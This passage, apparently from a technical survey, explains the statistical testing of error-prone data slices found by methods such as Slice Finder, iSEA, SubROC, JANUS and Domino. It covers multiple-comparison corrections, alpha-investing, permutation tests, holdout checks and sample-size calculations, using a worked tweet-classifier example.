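Slice Finder has to handle losses of any kind, so Chung and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages:

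*t* = (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside / size inside + variance outside / size outside).

With the error indicator as the loss, the average is the error rate and the variance is the error rate times the accuracy. For "bank",

*t* = (0.300 − 0.195) / √(0.21/120 + 0.157/2,280) ≈ 2.47,

which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.007. It is higher than the exact one because Welch's test takes the spread from the slice itself, and an error rate of 30% implies more spread than the 20% of the null hypothesis.

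The difference between Welch's test and the exact test is harmless for 120 tweets, but Welch's test can fail badly for tiny slices. Suppose a word occurs in only two tweets and the classifier gets both wrong. The variance inside the slice is then zero, *t* is close to 100, and the p-value is practically zero. The exact test correctly gives 0.04, since two tweets picked at random are both errors 4% of the time. Slice Finder can run into this problem because it has no minimum slice size, and a large part of the vocabulary in text occurs only two or three times.

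A p-value mixes the size of a difference with the amount of data. In a test set of 240,000 tweets, a word with 12,000 matches and an error rate of 21% would have a p-value of about 0.003, although hardly anyone would care about one extra error per hundred tweets. Chung and colleagues therefore also require a minimum effect size:

effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside).

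The word with 12,000 matches has an effect size of only 0.03, far below the 0.25 of "bank".

### Bootstrap intervals

iSEA offers a 95% confidence interval as an alternative to the p-value. It comes from the bootstrap, which in its simplest form draws 120 tweets from the 120 in the slice, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some turn up twice and others not at all. The program records the error rate of this new collection and repeats the draw many times. The middle 95% of the recorded rates form the interval, which for "bank" runs from about 22% to 38%.

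Unlike the p-value, the interval shows that the true error rate could be barely above the baseline or nearly double it. But like Welch's test, it is unreliable for tiny slices. If a slice holds five tweets and all are misclassified, every redrawn collection consists of errors too, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

### What iSEA tests

Yuan and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the slice's error rate is higher than the baseline. That should be the alternative hypothesis, since it is what a developer hopes to establish. Taken literally, their wording would make a small p-value evidence that the slice is not error-prone. This is presumably a slip, but their description of the method also doesn't name the test, so the p-values are hard to interpret with confidence.

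They also compare the slice with the full test set, which contains it. This makes the test too cautious, and can change the result when a slice is large and its error rate is only modestly different. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,400 tweets have an error rate of 21.5% and the others have 18.5%. Welch's test on the two halves gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03. The same test on the slice and the full set, treated as separate samples, gives 0.15, which would lead someone to drop the slice.

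The remaining problem has the opposite effect and is much worse. iSEA tests its rules on the same tweets in which it found them, and Yuan and colleagues describe no correction for the number of rules. Among 500 words that each occur in 120 tweets and have nothing to do with the errors, an average of 2.4 would have an error rate at least as high as that of "bank". If the words are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one would. The p-value of 0.0048 is correct for a word chosen in advance, but it is of little use for a word that a search picked because of its high error rate.

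The 5% minimum support reduces this problem because few words are that common. With only 60 eligible words, the probability falls to 25%, but pairs of words add to the number of candidates.

### Bonferroni and the number of tests

At a threshold of 0.05, 500 tests produce up to about 25 false positives on average. The exact test produces somewhat fewer because error counts are whole numbers. For example, a word with 120 matches must have at least 32 errors to pass, and an unrelated word reaches that count 4.3% of the time instead of 5%.

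The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 500 tests, the threshold is 0.05/500 = 0.0001, and "bank" would need 42 errors to meet it, but has only 36. With 36 errors, it would pass only if there were ten tests or fewer. A developer could fairly call the same 36 errors significant if they had suspected "bank" beforehand and tested nothing else, but not if they had found the word by searching.

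The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests, at or below 5%. It works however the tests are related, as long as each p-value is valid on its own.

The number of tests is easy to get wrong. It should include the words that iSEA's random forest discarded, because the forest uses the errors to shorten the word list and so tends to keep words that look bad by chance. It should also include rules that the program drops because their error rate is below the baseline. Words and rules removed by a filter that uses only support can be left out, because that filter doesn't use the errors. If 300 words occur in at least 40 tweets, they form 45,150 rules with one or two conditions, and Bonferroni's threshold is about one in 900,000, which "bank" and "river" pass easily.

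Allowing rules with three conditions raises the number of possible rules to 4.5 million and tightens the threshold to about one in 90 million. The riverbank slice, at one in 40 million, now fails the test, although the slice itself hasn't changed. Capping the number of conditions therefore keeps the threshold less strict as well as keeping rules readable, and the cap is worth setting before the search.

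### Controlling the share of false discoveries

A developer who can investigate twenty slices may not mind if one of them is false. In that case, it is better to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported slices that are false, than the family-wise error rate.

The share of discoveries that are false can be much higher than the significance threshold. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) describes an analyst who tests 100 possible correlations, ten of them real, with a test that detects a real one 80% of the time. At a threshold of 0.05, she finds on average eight real correlations and four or five false ones, so more than a third of her discoveries are false.

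The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *k* with *k* × 0.05 / *m*, where *m* is the number of tests. It finds the last rank at which the p-value is within its threshold and reports everything up to there. Suppose a search has tested 500 words, "bank" has the fifth-smallest p-value, and no word after it meets its threshold:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Within it? |
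|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | yes |
| 2 | 0.00012 | 0.0002 | yes |
| 3 | 0.00035 | 0.0003 | no |
| 4 | 0.00038 | 0.0004 | yes |
| 5 ("bank") | 0.0048 | 0.0005 | no |

The procedure reports the first four words, even though the third word's p-value is above its own threshold. The Bonferroni correction would report only the first. "Bank" would be reported only if nearly fifty words had p-values as small as its own.

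Aharoni and Rosset (2013) note in *Generalized Alpha Investing* that the procedure assumes either independent tests or a certain kind of positive dependence. Slices that share tweets tend to have high error rates together, and this positive dependence is harmless. But when two slices share no tweets, such as the shortest and the longest tweets, more errors in one leave fewer for the other, because the total number of errors is fixed. A search over text produces both kinds of dependence, so the assumption may not hold.

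The Benjamini-Yekutieli version is valid under any form of dependence between the tests. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, which is 6.79 for 500 tests. In the example, the first threshold drops to 0.000015 and only the first word remains. The thresholds for the first six ranks are lower than Bonferroni's 0.0001, so if the procedure reports six words or fewer, Bonferroni would report all of them, and perhaps others, with a stronger guarantee. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version is therefore useful only when there are many real slices to find.

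Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% means that the share of false findings in the whole list is at most 5% on average over many searches, though the share in a particular list can be higher. Zhao and colleagues prove that this limit also holds for a part of the list that the user picks without regard to the p-values. Their proof assumes that every reported finding is equally likely to be false, which is fine for a random pick. But a developer is more likely to pick the surprising slices, which may well be false more often than obvious ones.

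### Alpha-investing

Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg need the total number of tests. That number isn't known in advance for Slice Finder, because the search stops when it has found enough slices and can resume when a user moves a slider. Chung and colleagues therefore use alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine designed in *Alpha-Investing* for tests that arrive one at a time.

The method keeps a budget for testing, called "wealth", which usually starts at 0.05. A test at threshold *a* reduces the wealth by *a*/(1 − *a*) if the result is not significant. If the result is significant, the wealth increases instead, normally by 0.05, which allows more testing later.

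Slice Finder risks all its remaining wealth on each test. The first slice gets a threshold of 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. If it passes, the wealth doubles and the second slice gets a threshold of 0.091. If it fails, no wealth remains, and the rule, taken literally, allows no further discoveries. So "bank", with its Welch p-value of 0.007, passes if it is tested first but cannot pass after a failure. Chung and colleagues defend this strategy by arguing that their queue puts large slices first, and those are the most likely to be significant.

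Zhao and colleagues proposed more careful rules for people exploring data by hand. One rule spends the same fraction of the starting wealth on every test. If that fraction is a tenth of their usual starting wealth of 0.0475, the wealth lasts for ten tests in a row without a significant result, but the threshold is only 0.0047, and "bank" would just miss it even with the exact test. Another rule gives smaller slices a lower threshold, because they seldom yield convincing p-values and testing them would waste wealth.

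Alpha-investing's guarantee is also limited to the *marginal* false discovery rate, which is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries (plus a small constant in Foster and Stine's version). Suppose a search returns one false slice half of the time and 99 real ones the other half. The marginal rate is 0.5/50, or 1%, but the ordinary false discovery rate is 50%, because half of the searches return only a false slice. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) points out that alpha-investing has no general guarantee for the ordinary rate. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) later proved one for a class of such rules if the p-values of the true null hypotheses are independent of the others, a condition that overlapping slices don't meet.

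Even the marginal guarantee requires that a slice with no real effect passes at threshold *a* with a probability of at most *a*, whatever happened in earlier tests. Slice Finder undermines this by computing effect sizes first and then testing, on the same data, only the slices that reach the minimum. For example, an unrelated word that occurs in 20 tweets needs eight errors to reach an effect size of 0.4, which happens by chance about 3% of the time. But eight errors also give a Welch p-value of 0.045, which is below the first threshold. Every such word that reaches the test will therefore pass it, and each pass brings a reward. With 500 such words, the search would encounter about 16 false slices. The correction cannot stop them because the effect-size filter has already removed all the words that would have failed.

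Chung and colleagues compared alpha-investing with Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg on the census data, at levels up to 0.01. They report that alpha-investing and Benjamini-Hochberg let through more false discoveries than Bonferroni but also found more real slices, and that alpha-investing was slightly more accurate than Benjamini-Hochberg. It's hard to put much weight on these results because they appear only as a chart, and the researchers don't explain how they knew which slices in real data were false. They also contradict themselves on Bonferroni, calling it conservative and then attributing a high false discovery rate to it. With valid p-values, Bonferroni can't have a high false discovery rate, because it limits the family-wise error rate, which the false discovery rate never exceeds. Its weakness is that it misses real slices. The better argument for alpha-investing is that it works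 when nobody knows in advance how many tests will be run.

### Shuffling the errors

A permutation test measures what chance can do in the data at hand. The version based on the maximum statistic runs as follows:

1. Shuffle the error indicators among the tweets and leave the words where they are.
2. Compute the error-rate difference for every candidate and record the largest.
3. Repeat this many times.
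4. For each real slice, find the share of shuffles whose largest difference is at least as big as the slice's own.

That share is a p-value that already accounts for the number of candidates and the overlap between them. "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together, so they have the same error rate in every shuffle and count as one candidate, whereas a Bonferroni correction would count them as two.

The raw difference is a poor choice of statistic when slices vary in size. Among several hundred words with 40 matches each, the largest difference in a shuffle will often be 20 points, so "bank", at 10.5 points, would not appear significant however many tweets contain it. Recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest difference makes slices of different sizes comparable.

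The test controls the family-wise error rate when no candidate is related to the errors. Repantis and colleagues caution that this guarantee needs further conditions when only some candidates are related to the errors. The test also assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis any two tweets could swap error indicators without changing the joint distribution of the errors.

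They tried several corrections on half of their 160 document-lookup questions, with ten yes/no properties as candidates. The uncorrected exact test selected four properties at 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg selected two at 5% and six at 10%, and the maximum-statistic test, with half a million shuffles, selected three. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% can select more properties than the uncorrected test because its threshold for the sixth-smallest p-value is 6 × 0.10/10 = 0.06. The maximum-statistic test selected more properties than Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% despite its stricter goal, probably because several of the ten properties overlapped.

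For a method such as iSEA, the whole search has to be rerun on each shuffled copy of the errors. Recomputing only the final candidates isn't enough, because the random forest used the real errors to choose them. Al Rahwanji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics*, rerun the search this way on medical data, where the outcome is how long patients survive. They use the scores from shuffled copies to estimate how strong a false discovery can get, and add a Bonferroni correction when they report several groups. To reduce the number of runs, they convert the scores to p-values with a normal curve. This step is questionable because the best score of a search is a maximum, and maxima tend to have a longer upper tail than a normal curve.

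### Searching and testing on separate data

A simpler way to avoid testing results on the data used to find them is to split the data, search one part and test the results on the other. The tests still need a correction for the number of hypotheses. Zhao and colleagues show why with an example of 25 unrelated hypotheses, each of which has to pass at 0.05 in both halves. Each hypothesis has a probability of 0.05², or 0.0025, of passing by chance, but the probability that at least one of the 25 passes is about 6%.

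Splitting the data makes the correction less strict. If the search on the first half selects 25 of 500 words, only those 25 need a test on the second half, so Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/25 = 0.002 instead of 0.05/500 = 0.0001. The random forest, the effect-size filter and any other step that used the errors need no further correction, because none of them used the second half.

Splitting the data reduces statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a test had a power of 0.99 on all the data and 0.87 on half of it, and the probability of passing in both halves was 0.76. If the tweets containing "bank" split evenly, each half has 60 tweets and 18 errors, which gives an exact p-value of 0.039. That is low enough to pass a lenient search but far above the 0.002 threshold. Tweets containing both "bank" and "river", with 12 errors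 in 20 tweets, have a p-value of about 0.0001, so that rule passes.

SubROC, a tool for tabular data that Siegl and colleagues published in 2025, uses separate data to search for subgroups and to test them. In their experiments, they used one quarter of the data to train the classifier, one for the search, one for significance tests and one for a final evaluation. SubROC scores a classifier by how well it ranks examples, for instance by the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one (the ROC AUC). To test a subgroup, it draws 1,000 random subsets of the validation data with the same size and mix of classes as the subgroup. The p-value is the share of these subsets on which the classifier does at least as badly as it does on the subgroup. SubROC then uses the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure to correct for the number of subgroups.

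Matching the mix of classes would also be useful for text. If a sentiment classifier often misclassifies neutral tweets, tweets containing any word that is common in neutral tweets will tend to have a high error rate. Comparing the slice with random groups that have the same share of neutral tweets shows whether the word is associated with more errors than that share explains.

The number of subgroups that survived varied enormously. When Siegl and colleagues searched for the lowest ROC AUC without regard to size, the top five subgroups on census, income, bank-marketing and credit data averaged 22 to 27 examples, close to the minimum of 20, and of these twenty subgroups only one passed the test. With a score that also rewarded size and balanced classes, far more of the top 100 passed:

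| Dataset | Examples | Significant, of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 99 |
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 77 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 22 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 38 |

On a set of 690 credit approvals, the search returned 41 subgroups, and none of them passed the test. Splitting a text classifier's test set of 2,400 tweets in half leaves 1,200 in each half, which is closer in size to the credit set than to the census set.

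Some of these subgroups may pass too easily. With 1,000 random subsets, the p-value moves in steps of 0.001, but the first Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold for 100 subgroups is about 0.0001. A subgroup can meet that threshold only if none of the 1,000 subsets did as badly, which gives a p-value of zero, although the true probability could still be about 0.002. Repantis and colleagues avoid p-values of zero in their shuffles by adding one to both the count and the total. If SubROC did the same, its smallest possible p-value would be about 0.001, which meets the threshold only from the eleventh rank on, so it would report either no subgroups from a list of 100 or at least eleven. Drawing 100,000 subsets would make the steps small enough to avoid this problem, but would take a hundred times as much computation.

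### When the examples are related

All of these calculations treat each tweet as a separate piece of evidence, but tweets often repeat the same text. Suppose 20 of the 120 tweets with "bank" share one headline about a bank collapse, and the classifier misreads it every time. Counting the headline once leaves 101 tweets with 17 errors, an error rate of 16.8%, which is below the baseline. The exact test gave 0.0048 only because it counted the same error 20 times.

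Related tweets need not be copies. Survey statisticians use a simple formula for how much such groups inflate the variance of an average. If the examples come in groups of *g*, and the errors within a group have a correlation of *r*, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*g* − 1) × *r*.

If the 120 tweets with "bank" cover twelve events, with ten tweets each, and *r* is 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The tweets carry about as much information as 32 independent ones. The standard error grows from 3.7 to 7 percentage points, and the p-value rises to roughly 0.08 before any correction for the search.

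Clustered examples are a particular problem for slices defined by words, because tweets that share an unusual word are often about the same event. In iSEA's tweets from 2017, for example, "isis" and "kim jong un" were names in the news. Stricter thresholds don't solve this, since a headline with 60 copies would pass a Bonferroni correction too. Ordinary shuffles don't help either, because they scatter the copies' errors over unrelated tweets and so make clusters of errors look rarer than they are. Repantis and colleagues say that their checks on false reports do not cover clustered examples, and the papers on Slice Finder, iSEA and SubROC describe no adjustment for them.

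The remedy is to treat the event as the unit of analysis. A developer can remove near-copies before the search, or run the bootstrap on whole events instead of single tweets. A developer who splits the data should put all tweets about one event in the same part. Otherwise the headline about the bank collapse appears in both halves, and the second half is not an independent check on what was found in the first.

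## Whether discovered slices hold up on fresh data

A search returns the slices with the highest error rates it can find, and some of those rates are high partly by chance. The top slices therefore usually have lower error rates on new tweets.

### Why the top slice looks worse than it is

In the earlier example, 500 words each occur in 120 tweets and have a true error rate of 20%. Their error counts average 24, with a standard deviation of a little over four. If the words are independent, the word with the most errors will typically have 37 or 38, an error rate of about 31%, which is higher than the 30% for "bank". On a new test set, that word's error rate would drop back to about 20%.

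A strict significance test removes most such words, but it exaggerates the real weaknesses that pass. Suppose the true error rate on tweets with "bank" is 30%. With a Bonferroni correction for 500 words, "bank" passes only if a sample of 120 such tweets contains at least 42 errors, or 35%, so any sample that passes overstates the problem. About 14% of new samples would pass, and their average error rate would be nearly 37%.

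Card, Henderson and colleagues call this a Type-M (magnitude) error in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). In their illustration, 65% of all people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A survey of 25 people has only about a 30% chance of a significant result, because at least 18 of them, or 72%, must prefer the same system. Geneticists call the effect the winner's curse. According to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, the link between a gene variant and a trait tends to be weaker in a replication than in the study that discovered it.

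Summary figures suffer in the same way. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people in 5 to 150 equal groups and found that every common measure of the gap between groups, such as the highest accuracy minus the lowest, came out too large. For the variance, they could calculate by how much:

observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

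If the error rates of 500 words with 120 matches each had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their variance would be 25. Chance would account for 13.3 of that, so slightly less than half of the variance would reflect real differences between words. If the true rates roughly follow a normal curve, the best estimate of the true rate for a word measured at 10 points above the average is only about 4.7 points above it.

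Resampling the same data doesn't remove the exaggeration. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with the same true accuracy, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance in accuracy between groups excluded the true value of zero in all 1,000 simulations. The alternative is to measure the slice again on examples that weren't used to choose it.

### How JANUS checks a slice

Repantis and colleagues built such a check, called JANUS, in 2026. They tested it on Claude Haiku 4.5 answering questions, but like a slice search, it needs only the table of conditions and error indicators, so it can also check a text classifier. The procedure has five steps:

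1. Fix the list of conditions before looking at any errors in the discovery set or the holdout set.
2. Compute the error-rate difference for each condition on the discovery set.
3. Make decoys. A decoy is a copy of a condition whose yes/no values the program has shuffled among the examples, so any difference it shows is due to chance.
4. Use the decoys to choose a threshold, and select the conditions whose difference is at least that large in either direction.
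5. Recompute the selected differences on the holdout set. Report a condition only if the difference has the same direction as before and is at least 10 percentage points, with enough examples both inside and outside the slice.

The first step would rule out choosing the words with iSEA's random forest if the forest used errors from the discovery set. A developer could still run the forest on a third set of tweets and give the resulting list of words to JANUS.

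For the threshold, let *L* be the number of real conditions and *K* the number of decoys. At a given threshold, *R* real conditions and *D* decoys pass. The estimated share of false selections is

(*L* / *K*) × *D* / *R*,

with *R* counted as 1 if no real condition passes. JANUS takes the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. In the main experiment there were ten conditions and 200 decoys, and six of the conditions had differences of 25 points or more. At that threshold, up to 12 decoys could pass, because (10/200) × 12/6 = 0.10.

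### What survived and what didn't

That experiment used deliberately difficult chains of table lookups. Repantis and colleagues split its 160 questions in half, and JANUS confirmed all six conditions. The differences below are in percentage points.

| Condition | Discovery | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusingly similar rows | +44 | +34 |
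| Long chain, confusingly similar rows | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows late in their tables | −25 | −30 |

The three largest differences shrank by 10 to 19 points while the three smallest grew, as one would expect from selection by luck. Five of the six conditions involve long chains, so they amount to a single weakness. The model did better on questions that meet the remaining condition than on the others.

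The result of a holdout check can depend on which examples land in which half, a weakness that *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) also mentions. Over 200 other random splits of the same answers, JANUS confirmed the long chain every time but the three-part condition only 132 times.

JANUS confirmed no slices on two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the model got 44% of 150 wrong. LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents, and the model got 51% of 115 wrong. SliceLine, which ranks slices by a score, still returned slices with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2.

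An error rate of 93% in a small group may be due to chance. Suppose there are 40 conditions that each apply to half of the 115 LongBench questions. Combining them three at a time, counting "absent" as well as "present", gives about 79,000 groups, and a typical group holds 14 questions. If none of the conditions were related to the errors, about one such group in 1,500 would still contain 13 or more errors, or around fifty groups in total. This doesn't prove that SliceLine's groups were chance findings. JANUS tested single conditions on these benchmarks, but not SliceLine's combinations.

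A separate analysis of LongBench v2 tested some candidate conditions on both halves of the data, a discovery set and a holdout set. Of 34 candidates, 20 had a difference in error rate of at least 10 points on the discovery set, but with 57 examples, about 15 of 34 unrelated conditions would do so by chance. Only one of the 20, a high density of names and similar phrases in the document, passed an uncorrected significance test. The model made fewer errors on these documents, but the difference fell from 36 points on the discovery set to 5 on the holdout set.

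The holdout check is weak by itself. When Repantis and colleagues applied it to all 20 candidates without a discovery test, three passed. With 58 holdout examples, an unrelated condition has about a 22% chance of showing a 10-point difference in the required direction, so four or five candidates could have passed by chance.

### What JANUS misses and what it invents

Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum acceptable statistical power. Repantis and colleagues measured the power of JANUS by planting one real difference in simulated data with the same numbers of examples, conditions and decoys as in their experiments. The table gives the share of simulations in which JANUS confirmed the planted difference.

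| Set-up | Discovery / holdout examples | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Difference needed for about 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 80 / 80 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 75 / 75 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 55 / 60 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

So the empty results on the two benchmarks are very little evidence against moderate weaknesses. If a condition raised the error rate by 15 points, JANUS would miss it more than nine times in ten. Conditions based on the presence of a word would be even harder to detect, because each simulated condition covered half of the examples and most words appear in far fewer.

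JANUS also raised more false alarms than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a 10% false discovery rate. The researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any condition a method confirmed was a false alarm, and put both methods through the same holdout check. With the LongBench conditions, JANUS confirmed at least one condition in 8.5% of the runs and Benjamini-Hochberg in 1.4%. The gap was smaller in the other two set-ups, where the rates were 2.6% to 3.3% for JANUS and 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini-Hochberg.

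The small number of decoys explains much of this. With 41 conditions and 100 decoys, a condition with a larger difference than every decoy gets an estimated false share of zero and is selected. If all 141 differences are due to chance, the largest belongs to a real condition 41 times in 141, or 29% of the time. JANUS selected at least one condition on the discovery set in 23% of the runs, and overlap between the conditions probably explains some of the gap between 23% and 29%. With 1,000 decoys, false confirmations fell to 3.7%, still more than Benjamini-Hochberg allowed.

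Low power and false alarms together make a positive result hard to trust. In a LongBench-sized test with one real 10-point difference, JANUS would confirm that difference about 1.5% of the time and would confirm something false several times as often. A developer with a test set this small would do better to use Benjamini-Hochberg, which selected the same six conditions in the table-lookup experiment. It would also be better to treat an empty result as "not enough data".

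### How many tweets a 10-point difference needs

JANUS confirms a difference only if the observed difference on the holdout set is at least 10 points. When the true difference is exactly 10 points, the observed one falls short about half the time, however large the set. A developer who wants to confirm 10-point differences reliably has to lower that minimum or replace it with a significance test.

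For a significance test, a standard formula gives the number of tweets needed inside the slice:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) / *k*] / (*p* − *q*)².

Here *p* is the error rate inside the slice, *q* the rate outside it, and *k* the number of tweets outside for each one inside. *z*₁ depends on the significance threshold (1.64 for a one-sided 0.05), and *z*₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, a study of older patients, uses rates of 30% and 20% and gives a sample size of 229 people for each of two equal groups. If a word occurs in 5% of the tweets, there are 19 tweets outside its slice for each one inside. With the same rates, 134 tweets inside are then enough, because the rate outside is known much more precisely.

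The required number then depends on how many words the test has to allow for:

| Words to allow for | Threshold | Tweets with the word | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, chosen in advance | 0.05 | 134 | about 2,700 |
| 25, selected on other data | 0.002 | 302 | about 6,000 |
| All 500 | 0.0001 | 454 | about 9,100 |

The invented test set of 2,400 tweets is therefore nearly large enough to check a suspicion about "bank" but far too small to find the word by searching. A word that appears in 1% of the tweets would require sets about five times as large.

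The middle row covers only the holdout set, but the word must first get through the search. Suppose the search passes words with a p-value up to 0.05, which lets through about 25 of 500 unrelated words. Each stage needs a power of 90% to give the word an 81% chance of passing both. That takes about 3,700 tweets for discovery and 7,600 for the holdout, or 11,300 total. Splitting the data takes more tweets here than testing all 500 words on one set.

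Experiments in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (Liu, Zhang and Wong, 2011) showed the same disadvantage. Each of 100 artificial datasets contained 2,000 records, half of them in the class of interest, and a planted rule that matched 400 records, 60% of them in that class. A permutation test found the rule in almost every dataset, and the Bonferroni correction found it in 44. The holdout method found it less often than either, but also produced the fewest false positives. When 70% of the matching records were in the class, all the methods found the rule.

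Even if the slice "bank" passes a Bonferroni correction on the full data, its measured error rate is still exaggerated. A holdout set gives an estimate that the search could not have inflated, provided the developer reports it for every selected slice and not only for those that do well on the second test.

The discovery result is also a poor basis for choosing the size of the holdout set. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, the most common mistake in planning such comparisons is assuming too large an effect. Suppose the true difference for "bank" is 10 points but the discovery set showed 17. Using 17 in the formula would give a sample size of about 53 tweets with "bank", and the test would have a power of less than 50% instead of the intended 80%.

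### Simpler checks

Gao and colleagues learned their rules on 90% of the data and dropped every rule with an error rate below 60% on the other 10%. This is easy to do and leaves most of the data for the search, but it sets no minimum number of held-out examples that a rule must match. ViLBERT, their model for questions about pictures, had an overall error rate of about 31%. A rule unrelated to the model's errors would therefore pass about 31% of the time if it matched only one held-out question. If it matched three, it would pass when the model got at least two wrong, which would happen about 23% of the time.

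Many of their rules were about that rare. RoBERTa's rule about where birds live probably matches only three questions, and there is a 73% chance that none of them falls in the 10%. JANUS would reject such a rule for lack of support. JANUS's requirement of a *difference* also works at any baseline, whereas a fixed threshold of 60% would hardly filter anything for a model that is wrong on 55% of all examples.

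Larger groups seem to hold up better. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted benchmark questions into a tree of skills and marked the skills on which a language model's accuracy was significantly below a chosen threshold. It did not correct for the number of skills tested, but when it assigned new questions to the same tree, accuracy on the marked skills was still generally below the threshold. This was true on held-out parts of four benchmarks, and also for weak skills found on one mathematics benchmark and checked on another.

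Zeng and colleagues used much more data than was used for JANUS, with 4,000 questions to find weak mathematical skills and 1,000 to check them. But for the check, they pooled the new questions from all the skills marked as weak. The average over those questions can stay low even if some skills were marked by chance, so it is better evidence for the list as a whole than for any single skill on it.

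A slice that looks convincing to a reader needs the same check. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people to describe groups of images on which a model did badly, then tested the model on new images that fitted each description. People did better with groups from slice-discovery methods than with random errors, but their descriptions were only sometimes right. The number of images in a group that matched the description had no significant association with whether the model did worse on such images.

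### Using the holdout set more than once

A developer whose rule fails the check will be tempted to adjust it and try again. Correcting for the number of tests can handle this if the developer lists all the variants in advance, but not if each new variant depends on how the previous ones did, because the holdout set has then helped to choose the rule. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that machine-learning competitions and the tuning of model settings reuse holdout data in this way.

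Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst submits a quantity, such as the share of tweets that contain "bank" and are mislabelled. If its average on the holdout set is close to its average on the discovery set, the program reports only that the two agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with random noise added. Each answer reveals so little about the holdout set that an analyst can ask very many questions before overfitting to it, as long as most of the submitted findings are sound. Slices from an uncorrected search often aren't sound, and each failure leaves less protection for later questions. A developer who expects many failures is better off labelling new tweets for the final check.

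## Grouping examples first and describing them afterwards

A rule can't describe errors that share a meaning but no word, property or tag in the table. Clustering methods may catch these errors because they group the examples before describing them. They give each whole text an embedding, much as Premise does for single words, and group texts with similar embeddings, since those texts usually have similar meanings.

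Plain clustering does not use the classifier's errors, and in Chung and colleagues' comparison it hardly helped to find them. The newer methods therefore also use the errors to form the groups or choose among them.

### How Domino forms a group

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, designed their method for images and medical signals, but its central step works on any embedding. It assumes that each example belongs to one of a fixed number of groups, and that three things vary independently within a group:

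- The embeddings follow a normal distribution, so they form a cloud around a centre.
- The correct labels have fixed probabilities, such as 90% neutral and 10% negative.
- The classifier's predictions have fixed probabilities of their own.

For an example with embedding *z*, correct label *y* and prediction *ŷ*, each group *j* gets the score

P(*j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × P(*y* | *j*)^γ × P(*ŷ* | *j*)^γ,

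where P(*j*) is the group's share of the data. The example's probability of belonging to a group is that group's score divided by the sum of all the scores. The weight γ sets how much the label and the prediction count compared with the embedding. At γ = 0, this is ordinary clustering.

Suppose there are two groups of tweets of equal size. In the first, about riverbanks, the correct label is neutral for 90% of the tweets. In the second, about finance, it is neutral for 20%. The classifier labels 90% of the tweets in each group negative. It also mislabels as negative a neutral tweet about a bank beside a canal. This tweet's embedding is four times as probable in the finance group as in the riverbank group.

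| γ | Score for riverbanks | Score for finance | Probability of riverbanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.00000014 | nearly 100% |

Nobody knows the groups in advance, so Domino starts with a rough division. It then repeatedly computes each example's probability of belonging to each group and uses these probabilities as weights to re-estimate each group's centre, spread, labels and predictions. When the fit stops improving, it returns the groups whose labels and predictions differ most. Johnson and colleagues give 10 as the default for γ. That looks extreme in this example, but real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, and their probabilities can differ between groups by far more than a factor of four.

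Because of the independence assumption, if half of a group's labels and half of its predictions are neutral, Domino's model fits equally well whether the classifier got every tweet right or every tweet wrong. Errors show up only in groups where nearly all the labels are the same and nearly all the predictions are the same. Domino therefore favours groups with one kind of error, such as neutral tweets that the classifier labelled negative. Negative tweets about riverbanks that it labelled neutral would probably end up in another group, whereas the rule "bank and river" catches both kinds of error.

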